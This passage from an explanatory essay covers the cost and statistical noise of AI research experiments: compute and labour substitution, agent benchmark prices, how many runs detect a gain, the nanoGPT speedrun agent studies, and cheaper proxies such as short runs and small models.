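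They estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). A σ above 1 means the two are substitutes, and a σ below 1 means they are complements. The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do. If wages rise relative to the price of compute and companies respond by buying much more compute per employee, the two must be fairly easy to swap.

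In the baseline model, Whitfill and Wu counted research compute in raw operations. The price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, and the labs' compute per employee grew even faster than that price fell. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

In the second model they counted *frontier experiments*, each of which uses a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training runs. This reverses the price trend. Suppose operations become ten times cheaper while the largest runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment at 1% of the size of the largest run then costs ten times as much as before. Frontier experiments did become more expensive relative to staff. If people could easily have replaced them, the labs should have shifted spending towards people, but the share spent on wages fell. The estimate was σ =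 −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without a matching increase in experiments.

Both estimates have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every lab in every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts the training-compute figures on both sides of the second regression, so the model's very close fit to the data is only weak evidence for the model.

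Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate is sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. An alternative calculation lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, where labour and compute become complements. They also note that adding training compute to the baseline model changed the estimate drastically, which should not have happened if the model were right. So the data give some reason to doubt that labour and compute are strong substitutes, but they can't show how low the ceiling is. The two economists plan randomised trials, which would test this more directly.

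Later work has mostly assumed an answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck if compute and model capabilities are strong complements, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's role to future research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, halving compute growth also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Adding human researchers as a second input only changes the reduction from 50% to about 45%.

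### The price of testing an agent

A researcher who changes how an AI agent works may not need to train a model, but still has to test the change. An agent can take dozens of steps on one task, and each step requires at least one paid call to a language model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects, cost between $715 and $935 at June 2026 prices, depending on the model. The cheapest pass cost about as much as 190 training runs of the 124-million-parameter model. On a related benchmark that includes images, the most expensive pass cost $2,270.

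A team developing an agent may run such a benchmark dozens of times while adjusting its prompts and software. Thirty runs at $760 each cost $22,800.

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 *rollouts*, each a single attempt by an agent at one task. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. A rollout cost less than $2 on average, but the average cost of evaluating one agent ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 on the most expensive. They left out one model-benchmark combination because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

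Spending more solved some of the researchers' problems. Running evaluations on hundreds of rented machines at once cut the time from weeks to hours. But one set of results they had paid for was worthless because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test. They found the mistake by analysing the agents' logs, and more computing power would only have produced more invalid results.

Researchers can save money by running less of each test. Shi and colleagues trained software on records of earlier agents to predict whether an attempt would succeed, and stopped the attempt once the prediction was certain enough. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 26% of the steps and changed each agent's score by about one percentage point on average. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, because tasks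 that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish better agents from worse ones. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and mostly preserved the ranking of agents, though a small set of tasks was much less reliable for predicting scores than rankings.

Someone who only wants to pick a good agent can save even more with *successive halving*, in which every candidate attempts a few tasks, the weaker ones drop out, and the rest attempt more. Like the batched experiments described earlier, it works because bad options are usually easy to rule out. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports that this method reached its selection target for 6.6% of the cost of full testing on SWE-bench when the cost of each task was known in advance. The advantage was smaller when task costs weren't known.

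The savings matter most when two agents have similar accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to test one agent and $1,577 to test another. The agents' accuracy differed by two percentage points, or six tasks. The researchers ran each agent only once, and repeating the comparison to see whether the gap held up would have cost another $1,748.

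## Noise: how many repeats a result needs

Kapoor and colleagues' two web-browsing agents scored two percentage points apart, and running both a second time would probably not have shown which was better. The number of runs needed depends on how much the scores vary by chance, how small a difference matters, and how often the researcher is willing to be wrong.

### A rule for the number of runs

Suppose a researcher runs each of two methods n times and compares the averages. Four quantities determine how large n has to be:

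- σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score when someone repeats the same method with new seeds.
- Δ is the effect size that the researcher wants to be able to detect.
- z_α sets how strict the test is. It is the number of standard errors by which the averages must differ before the researcher concludes that the methods differ. A value of 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when the methods are equally good.
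- z_β sets how reliably the test finds a real difference. A value of 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size Δ. Statisticians call this chance the test's power.

The average of n runs has a variance of σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, so its standard deviation, the standard error, is

s = σ√(2/n).

If the methods are equally good, the observed difference varies around zero and rarely exceeds z_α × s. If the true difference is Δ, the observed difference varies around Δ instead. It passes the threshold often enough only if Δ is at least z_β × s above it, so the smallest sufficient n satisfies Δ = (z_α + z_β) × s. Solving for n gives

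n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

runs per method. With the usual values of 1.96 and 0.84, this is about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

Detecting a difference as large as σ therefore takes 16 runs of each method. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of runs needed, because Δ is squared. Lowering the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 0.1% raises z_α from 1.96 to 3.29, which only slightly more than doubles n.

The rule assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the researcher already knows σ. A researcher with two runs of each method and no earlier data has to estimate σ from those four runs, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 4.3. The researcher will then miss many differences that the test would have detected with a known σ.

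### Small gains on agent benchmarks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured σ for coding agents. The study ran three language models in two different agent programs, each at two settings, and repeated every combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

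For a 1-point gain with σ = 1.5, the rule gives 15.7 × 2.25 = 35.3, which rounds up to 36 runs per agent. Bjarnason and colleagues list the same number in their table of required runs. A 2-point gain takes 9 runs and a 5-point gain takes 2. With the lowest σ they observed, 0.7, a 1-point gain takes 8 runs.

If the web-browsing agents' scores vary as much as this, comparing them properly would take nine runs each and cost about $15,700. It might well take more runs, since their benchmark has only 300 tasks and smaller tests are usually noisier.

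Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied about as much when the model's temperature was set to zero, so that it always picked the most likely next token. Small rounding differences in the computation can still change a token, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on what it has already written. In one case, two runs on the same task produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. One run then proposed to "search" for a piece of code, looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The other proposed to "check" the source, searched the whole directory and solved the task.

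In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) found similar noise while developing a method for training coding agents. Across 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each, the median standard deviation was 1.2 points, and they note that published gains in the field are typically 1 to 3 points. In one experiment, they trained models on records of other agents' work, cut short to fit the model's input limit. Records that kept about 95% of the steps worked best with two of the seeds. With the other seed, 92% was best and 95% did 2.2 points worse, so a study with one seed could have reported either result.

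Shen and colleagues recommend a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 2, meaning a difference at least twice its standard error. For a 1-point gain, their formula gives 6 seeds, their table gives about 15, and the sample-size rule gives 23. The formula gives too few seeds because it includes the noise from only one of the two methods. Even with the noise from both included, a true difference of two standard errors would pass a 5% significance test only about half the time.

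### The nanoGPT speedrun

Training losses are much less noisy relative to the differences that researchers look for. The best public example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest started by Keller Jordan to train a 124-million-parameter GPT model to a validation loss of 3.28 as efficiently as possible. The original contest measures training time on eight H100 GPUs. The record was just under three minutes in early 2025, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) puts it at about 82 seconds after 81 successive records. A newer track counts training steps instead. It fixes the model and data, and contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate schedule and the starting parameters.

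A single run that reaches a loss of 3.28 doesn't count as a record, since someone could keep trying seeds until one was lucky. The rules in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, require enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. That means results this good would occur less than 1% of the time if the true average just missed the target. In a related OpenAI contest, whose rules are on the documentation site Mintlify, a new record must also beat the old one by at least 0.005 in loss. Requiring a minimum gain avoids the many runs needed to confirm a tiny improvement.

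Prime Intellect has used the optimizer track to study AI research agents twice. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes two weeks of work by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents' roughly 10,000 runs used about 14,000 H200-hours, an average of 1.4 per run. The best result, by Claude Code, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record that Prime Intellect used as its baseline.

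The August study, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 153 autonomous runs by 18 models, some lasting more than a week. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs, no internet access, and a starting recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was already 2,600 steps. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726.

To claim a record in the August study, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds, so it couldn't pick lucky ones. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, slightly under the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe exactly at the target would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

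These figures are enough to work out σ. A normally distributed average falls 3.09 standard errors below its true value about one time in a thousand, and the standard error of eight runs is σ/√8. The margin is 0.00141, so

σ = 0.00141 × √8 / 3.09 ≈ 0.0013.

As a rough check, ten runs in *modded nanoGPT WR* had a spread of 0.00145, although they came from the timed track, where the model is different. With σ = 0.0013, the sample-size rule gives:

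| True difference in loss | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 107 |
| 0.001 | 27 |
| 0.002 | 7 |
| 0.005 | 2 |

In the timed track, cutting a run from 1,440 steps to 1,410 raised the loss by 0.00375. At that rate, a loss difference of 0.001 corresponds to about eight steps, or roughly half a percent of the training run. Detecting a gain that small takes dozens of runs, while two runs are enough to detect a gain of 40 steps.

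A record attempt needs fewer runs than a comparison between two recipes because the 3.28 target is a fixed number without noise. The variance of the difference is σ²/n instead of 2σ²/n, so the new recipe needs half as many runs and the other recipe needs none. However, the strict margin means that some recipes whose true average is below 3.28 still miss the record. A recipe with a true average of 3.27859 passes only half the time, and one needs a true average of about 3.2782 to have an 80% chance of passing.

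### Comparing recipes on the same seed

In the August study, the instructions to the agents included a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves instead of relying on it. In 42 runs, they also discovered that training the same recipe twice on the same seed gives slightly different losses, a fact Prime Intellect had left out on purpose. These differences occur because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable, and they are much smaller than the differences between seeds.

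That makes it useful to give both recipes the same seed. Some seeds produce an easier start or a better order of the training text, and if both recipes benefit equally, the benefit cancels when the researcher subtracts one loss from the other. Let ρ be the correlation between the two recipes' losses across seeds. The variance of the difference within a pair of runs is then 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the number of pairs becomes

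n = 2σ²(1 − ρ)(z_α + z_β)² / Δ².

Detecting a difference of 0.001 would take 3 pairs instead of 27 if ρ = 0.9, but sharing a seed does not reduce the number of pairs needed if ρ = 0.

Prime Intellect doesn't report ρ, and the small variation between reruns of one recipe doesn't prove that ρ is high. An optimizer change may happen to suit one seed's starting parameters but not another's, and repeating the comparison on the same seed would reproduce that accident. Several agents redesigned their first tests around shared seeds, which makes sense for quickly sorting ideas, but a reliable result still requires several seeds.

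### How the stronger agents used their runs

The agents mostly came up with similar ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes much of the difference in their results to how they handled experiments. The weaker agents rejected families of ideas after one seed and discarded gains too small to pass the record test alone. The stronger agents ran borderline ideas on three seeds, and ran all eight only when they judged, from their estimate of the noise, that the recipe had a good chance of passing.

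Testing ideas in stages, as successive halving does, saves a lot of computing. Giving 100 ideas eight runs each takes 800 runs, while giving each idea one run, the best 20 three more and the best two another eight takes 176. Some good ideas will fail the single-run test by bad luck, so near misses are worth returning to later.

The stronger agents also retested ideas when the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a record by returning to an optimizer setting it had tuned under an earlier recipe. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new form of normalization had made them useless. Fable 5 gained 31 steps from one late retest. More seeds under the old recipe would not have revealed these gains, because the earlier results may have been correct for that recipe.

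Repeating an experiment doesn't correct bias caused by faulty code. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful normalization method because its own implementation had scaling errors.

Runs in which agents measured the noise themselves were concentrated near the top of the results. This suggests careful measurement helps, but it is weak evidence that measurement caused the success, because a stronger model is likely to do better at other parts of research too.

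### Why the best of many results looks too good

The sample-size rule applies to a single comparison planned in advance. A search makes hundreds of comparisons and keeps the highest scores, which tend to include some good luck.

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect and runs each once. With σ = 0.0013, the best result will on average be 2.5 standard deviations below the true loss, an apparent improvement of 0.0033. On average, this gain would vanish if the agent reran that change on a new seed. A stricter threshold reduces the risk of a lucky pass, but the risk still grows with the number of attempts. If an agent made 100 independent attempts with recipes exactly at the target, at least one would pass a test with a one-in-a-thousand false-positive rate about 10% of the time.

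A list of records doesn't show how many attempts lie behind it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that the speedrun's public record includes only the ideas that worked, not the failures of humans and agents.

Prime Intellect's ranking of models also involves selection. For most models, the company started at least three research runs, kept the best after about 24 hours and continued it if it looked promising. At that point, two runs with the same model and software typically differed by about 54 steps, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 48 steps. The best of three runs would then be about 40 steps better than the model's average.

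In the *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* results table, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were 35 steps apart after 24 hours, a gap too small to establish which was better at that stage. The 230-step gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7 is much harder to explain by chance. Selecting the best run makes every model look better by about the same amount if each had the same number of tries, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about models with similar scores.

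A false improvement also affects the experiments that follow it. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) calls this *champion pollution*, where the champion is the best version found so far. Once an agent accepts a harmful change, it builds every later version on it. The champion's recorded score may also be better than its true performance, so a change that helps can appear to make things worse.

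In the May speedrun study, agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had them remove one component at a time from Claude's last recipe and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps because some components had been hurting performance. Those components may have been added by chance, or may have helped at first and stopped helping as the recipe changed.

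### PACE's betting test

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how many false improvements accumulate when an agent keeps every change that raises its score, a rule called greedy acceptance. The experiments used small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In each round, another model proposed an edit to the agent's instructions, and the agent answered the same 40 school maths problems. Accuracy measured on 40 answers can have a standard deviation of up to 8 percentage points, so a useless edit often appears to help.

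When no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run. ZayxShawn checked these changes on 120 fresh problems and found that 72% to 100% of them did not raise accuracy. The smallest model ended 4.9 points worse than it had started, while the largest model's accuracy was unchanged.

PACE replaces greedy acceptance with a test that works like a series of bets:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
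2. Give the old and new versions the same problem. If both are right or both are wrong, move on to another problem.
3. If only the new version is right, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the old version is right, halve the stake.
4. Accept the change as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the problems run out first, reject it.

If a change makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 and the bet is fair. In a fair game that starts with a stake of 1, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. This holds however often the researcher checks the stake, so the test is called *anytime-valid*. With an ordinary 5% test, a researcher who checks the result after every problem and stops at the first significant one will raise false alarms much more often than 5% of the time.

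Eight wins in a row are enough to accept a change, because 1.5⁸ is about 26. With one loss, a change needs ten wins. If the agent answers each of the 40 problems only once, a change therefore has to add at least eight correct answers, or 20 percentage points. This protects well against noise, but small improvements have little chance of passing.

ZayxShawn tested both sides of this trade-off. In one set of experiments, the agent's instructions contained a deliberately harmful line, and removing it was a large, real improvement. PACE accepted only that change and used about 18% fewer problems than greedy acceptance. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false. With a milder line, whose removal was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average, while greedy acceptance gained all 18.

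A simpler test that compared both versions on a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE when the improvement was large. Most of the benefit may therefore come from requiring real evidence before accepting a change, with the betting mainly reducing the number of problems needed. The guarantee applies to each change separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless changes could still accept up to five on average. ZayxShawn's percentages are rather noisy because they come from only three to five runs per setting.

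### AutoScientists' rerun rule

Gao and colleagues use a cheaper rule in AutoScientists, a system in which teams of AI agents run experiments together. One of its tasks is Karpathy's five-minute autoresearch benchmark. After an agent trains a changed version, the system does the following:

1. Calculate the improvement over the champion's score.
2. If the improvement is more than 2σ, make the new version the champion.
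3. If it is above zero but no more than 2σ, train the new version again with a second seed. Make it the champion only if both runs beat the old one.
4. If there is no improvement, discard the change.

The system estimates σ from the reruns in step 3, so it doesn't spend any runs on measuring noise alone. If two runs of the same code give scores a and b, their squared difference is on average 2σ². With n such pairs, the estimate is

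σ = √[sum of (a − b)² / 2n].

It begins using this estimate after three pairs and fixes it after five. Until then, it uses a deliberately wide default.

The rule is much better at stopping harmful changes than useless ones. The figures here assume that the champion's true score is known exactly. Greedy acceptance would keep a useless change half the time, while the rerun rule keeps it about 26% of the time. For a change that makes the score worse by σ, the chance falls from 16% to under 3%. A change that improves the score by σ is still kept 73% of the time, compared with 84% under greedy acceptance. This is a worthwhile improvement for one additional run on borderline changes, though many useless edits will still accumulate in a long search.

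Gao and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.0007 bits per byte on the autoresearch benchmark. Red Hat's run of Karpathy's program kept 29 edits after one training run each and lowered the loss by 2.3%. If the loss started near the usual 1.0, each accepted edit lowered it by about 0.0008 on average. Two runs of identical code differ by about that much by chance, so nobody could tell from those results which of the 29 edits helped. But the total improvement of about 0.023 is more than 30 times σ, far too large to be luck. Hill-climbing on a noisy loss can therefore make real progress even when many of its individual decisions are wrong.

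Gao and colleagues also started both AutoScientists and Karpathy's single-agent program from the same champion, which had a score of 0.9777. AutoScientists accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while the single agent accepted none in 100. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider range of ideas AutoScientists tried. Noise may also have contributed, because the champion was chosen for its low score, which was probably partly luck, and the single agent had to beat that score. One of the seven accepted changes was a recalibration of the starting champion against the noise.

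### What it costs to average out the noise

A loss difference of 0.001 in the speedrun and a 1-point gain on SWE-bench Verified are each about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, so they are about equally hard to detect in a single run. Detecting the loss difference takes 54 runs in total, or about 76 chip-hours at the May study's average of 1.4 H200-hours per run. That would cost about $220 at the H100 price used earlier. Detecting the benchmark gain takes 72 full passes, which would cost $51,000 to $67,000 at the prices Shi and colleagues report. Even if H200s cost twice as much as H100s, the benchmark comparison would be more than 100 times as expensive as the speedrun comparison.

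Loss is therefore a good signal for small models because its noise is well measured, small compared with many useful gains, and takes little compute to average out. But the noise varies between setups. The 300-million-parameter runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* had a standard deviation of 0.008, six times that of the speedrun. At that level, detecting a difference of 0.005 takes 41 runs per method instead of 2.

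Repeats also quickly become more expensive as models grow. At 12.4 billion parameters, where one run costs about $38,000, a comparison with 27 runs per method would cost about $2 million. Larger models may have a different σ, but measuring it would take several runs.

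## Proxies: giving up accuracy for speed and price

Few teams would spend $2 million to learn which of two training methods is slightly better, so most measure a proxy. They train for less time, train a smaller model, or score the model on stored data before any user sees it. The answer comes sooner and costs less, but the method that scores best on the proxy may not be the best on the outcome that matters. The value of the trade depends on how biased the proxy is and how many more ideas it lets the team test.

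### A thousand cheap checks or ten accurate ones

Suppose a team has many candidate methods whose true quality follows a normal distribution. A proxy gives each candidate a score, also normally distributed, and the correlation between score and quality is r. A candidate that scores s standard deviations above average is then, on average, r × s standard deviations better than average. If the team tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score, its expected gain is

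r × E[max of N],

where E[max of N] is the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This grows slowly:

| Candidates tested | E[max of N] |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

Ten perfectly accurate checks (r = 1) give an expected gain of 1.54. If the same budget pays for 1,000 proxy checks, the expected gain is 3.24r, which is larger when r exceeds 1.54/3.24, or about 0.475. A proxy that costs a hundredth as much can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still be the better choice.

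More candidates soon stop helping, though. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the gain by only 19%, whatever the value of r. For a team that already tests 1,000 candidates, improving the correlation by 0.1 is worth as much as a large increase in testing:

| Improvement in r | Equivalent increase in candidates |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | about 75 times |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | about 12 times |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | about 4.5 times |

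Repeating each check can also raise r, but only up to the limit that bias sets.

A team can also use a poor proxy to choose which candidates to check accurately, even if the proxy is a bad way to pick the winner. Suppose the team runs 1,000 proxy checks with r = 0.3, then gives the ten highest-scoring candidates an accurate check. The expected gain is about 2.3. Spending the same total on 20 accurate checks would give 1.9, and spending it all on 2,000 proxy checks would give only 1.0.

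### Why better screening didn't produce more drugs

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) used a similar model to study why the cost of developing a new drug, after inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 even though the tools greatly improved. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and in the 1980s and 1990s the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold.

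Drug researchers screen compounds on proxies such as cell cultures and diseased animals before they test them on patients. In one model of this process, compounds go forward if their proxy score passes a threshold, and success is measured by the share of selected compounds that would work. The model uses r for the correlation between a compound's proxy score and how well it works. When good compounds were rare, raising r by 0.1 often helped more than screening ten times as many compounds, and could even offset a hundredfold difference in the number screened. When r was very low, extra screening barely helped.

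Several mediocre tests in a row did worse than one good test. When each test passed the top tenth of compounds, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good compound for every 14 screened. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 found one for every 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 found one for every 70.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that drug researchers' proxies have become less accurate over time because the best ones are no longer needed. A good animal model of a disease leads to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases that lack such a model. This hypothesis is hard to test because researchers seldom know r. Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 in r too small to matter or impossible to measure.

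### Shorter runs

In AI research, the simplest proxy is a training run that ends early. Successive halving, which the section on cost mentioned as a way to choose among agents, uses early results to decide which runs deserve more compute. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to training settings:

1. Count how many times the candidates can be halved before one remains, and divide the compute budget equally among that many rounds.
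2. In each round, share the compute equally among the remaining candidates.
3. Measure each candidate's validation loss and discard the worse half.
4. Continue training the survivors from where they stopped.

With 16 candidates and 64 GPU-hours, each of the four rounds gets 16 hours:

| Round | Candidates | Extra hours each | Total hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
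| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

Training all 16 candidates for 15 hours would take 240 hours. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, successive halving typically reached about the same accuracy as standard methods in a tenth of the time.

An early loss can never prove that a candidate is bad, because nobody knows how quickly the candidate will improve. The ranking of two candidates is guaranteed to be correct only once each loss differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final losses. If two candidates will end at 3.28 and 3.30, each must be within 0.01 of its final loss. Most bad candidates end up much further behind than that, so discarding them early is usually safe. But this can also eliminate a *slow starter* that would have overtaken the others later.

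Language-model training usually begins with a warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found that with a high peak rate, a longer warm-up made the loss worse at first and better later, even when the runs with shorter and longer warm-ups were both stable. They attribute this to the loss curving steeply in some directions and gently in others. Large steps overshoot in the steep directions and remove little of the error there, while the smaller steps of the warm-up remove it efficiently. In the gentle directions, small steps just slow progress.

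The best runs tested lasted 128,000 steps and spent 23% to 39% of them warming up. Someone who compared candidates early could discard those settings. They might also wrongly conclude that high learning rates don't work, since these did well only with long warm-ups.

Stopping a long run partway through can also give the wrong ranking. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so they recommend comparing only finished runs. A short run that completes its own learning-rate schedule avoids this problem, though it can still favour methods that do best with little data.

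Slow starters matter more often when learning curves cross more often. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained mostly classical learning algorithms on growing amounts of tabular data. About 14% of the learning curves were irregular, for example because performance got worse with more data. Successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best algorithm from a group whose curves rarely crossed, but less often when the curves crossed frequently.

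The simplest remedy is to stop halving sooner. In *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) simulated searches among 256 networks that predict clicks on advertisements. When they kept 32 or more finalists, the best network was among them in all 100 simulations, for each of three network types. They also tried predicting each network's final performance from its early results. This worked fairly well, but the predictor needed fully trained networks to learn from, and keeping more finalists was a better use of the compute.

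Another remedy is to vary how early candidates are cut. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes Hyperband, which runs several versions of successive halving side by side. Some start with many candidates and short runs, and others with fewer candidates and longer runs.

Prediction works better when researchers know the shape of the loss curves. Topollai and Choromanska fitted a formula to the first 32,000 steps of training and used it to choose the warm-up for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, the chosen warm-ups gave a final loss 0.0016 above the lowest loss among the durations they had tried. Two common rules of thumb, a warm-up of 1,000 steps and one of 10% of the run, gave losses 0.013 to 0.014 above it. So the short runs contained enough information to choose a good warm-up, but the ranking of the warm-ups at that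 point didn't show which to choose.

### Smaller models

Since training cost grows roughly with the square of model size, small models save even more than short runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested when small models' results hold for larger ones. They took models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 collections of text, and scored them on 30 benchmarks. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better score at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters. The share of pairs for which it did is the *decision accuracy*, which would be 50% by guessing.

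They also defined two properties of a benchmark:

- *Signal* is the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score.
- *Noise* is the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of its training run, divided by the average of those scores.

Comparing a model's checkpoints is a cheap way to estimate the noise in a benchmark without repeating the training run. The researchers trained 20 further models with different starting parameters or data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between those models also tended to vary a lot between checkpoints.

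Neither signal nor noise alone said much about decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it across benchmarks. With 150-million-parameter models as the proxy, decision accuracy varied widely:

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 74% | 95% |
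| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55% | 80% |
| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46% | 77% |
| Average score on all 30 | 77% | 84% |

These percentages can be converted into values of r. If both sets of scores are normally distributed,

decision accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

An accuracy of 77% corresponds to r = 0.75, and 55% to r = 0.16. If the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, ten runs at 1 billion parameters take as much compute as about 440 runs at 150 million. By the earlier calculation, the small runs are the better choice if r exceeds about 0.51, a decision accuracy of about 67%. With the usual scores, HellaSwag is above that threshold, while SocialIQA and the two maths benchmarks are not.

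Small models solve hardly any of the maths problems, so luck largely decides which one scores higher. Bits per byte avoids this by measuring how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, even if it would never produce that answer. But Heineman and colleagues use bits per byte for both the small and the large models when they calculate decision accuracy. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore shows that small models predict which large model will give correct answers more probability, but not that they predict which one will solve more problems.

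Reducing noise helped in other ways too. Averaging scores over the final checkpoints raised the decision accuracy of 60-million-parameter models on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy on MMLU by 2.6 points, perhaps partly because many of the noisiest subjects contain wrong answer keys.

Training at several sizes and extrapolating the trend isn't always a better use of compute than training at one small size. *DataDecide* (2025), the project that produced the 25-collection models, tried eight ways of extrapolating. None gave more accurate decisions for the same compute than ranking the models at one size.

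Data teams often train every small model with identical settings to make the comparison fair. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and Lyu, 2025) found that a minor change to those settings can reverse the conclusion, because different data work best with different settings. Lowering the learning rate in the small runs cost almost nothing and made their ranking of 23 datasets agree closely with the ranking from large, fully tuned models.

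The gap in size between the proxy and the full model matters too. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found almost the same ranking of optimizers at 210 million parameters as at 124 million. But Wen and colleagues found that much of the best optimizers' advantage disappeared over a tenfold increase in size. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over when he doubled the number of layers, but an alignment method described in a later section did well in small experiments and failed on a production model.

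### Advances that small models may miss

A more serious worry is that the most valuable ideas may look useless at small scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) distinguishes *compute-independent* advances, which help at every size, from *compute-dependent* ones, which help only with a lot of compute. He and his colleagues tested several advances on a 165-million-parameter model. Three compute-independent ones together cut training compute by a factor of 3.5. The compute-dependent ones did nothing or slightly hurt, according to the underlying paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Yet Josephson estimates that the most important of these, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. He attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to compute-dependent advances.

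If he is right, a lab that tests ideas only on small models will discard its best ideas, and AI systems will not be able to improve themselves quickly without large amounts of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case, in which a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough training compute to use it.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The experiments used one model size, so they could not show that any advance helps more at a larger one, and the classification relied partly on earlier literature. Multi-query attention, one of Josephson's main examples, saves memory but does not reduce training compute. A test that measures only loss would miss the memory saving at any model size.

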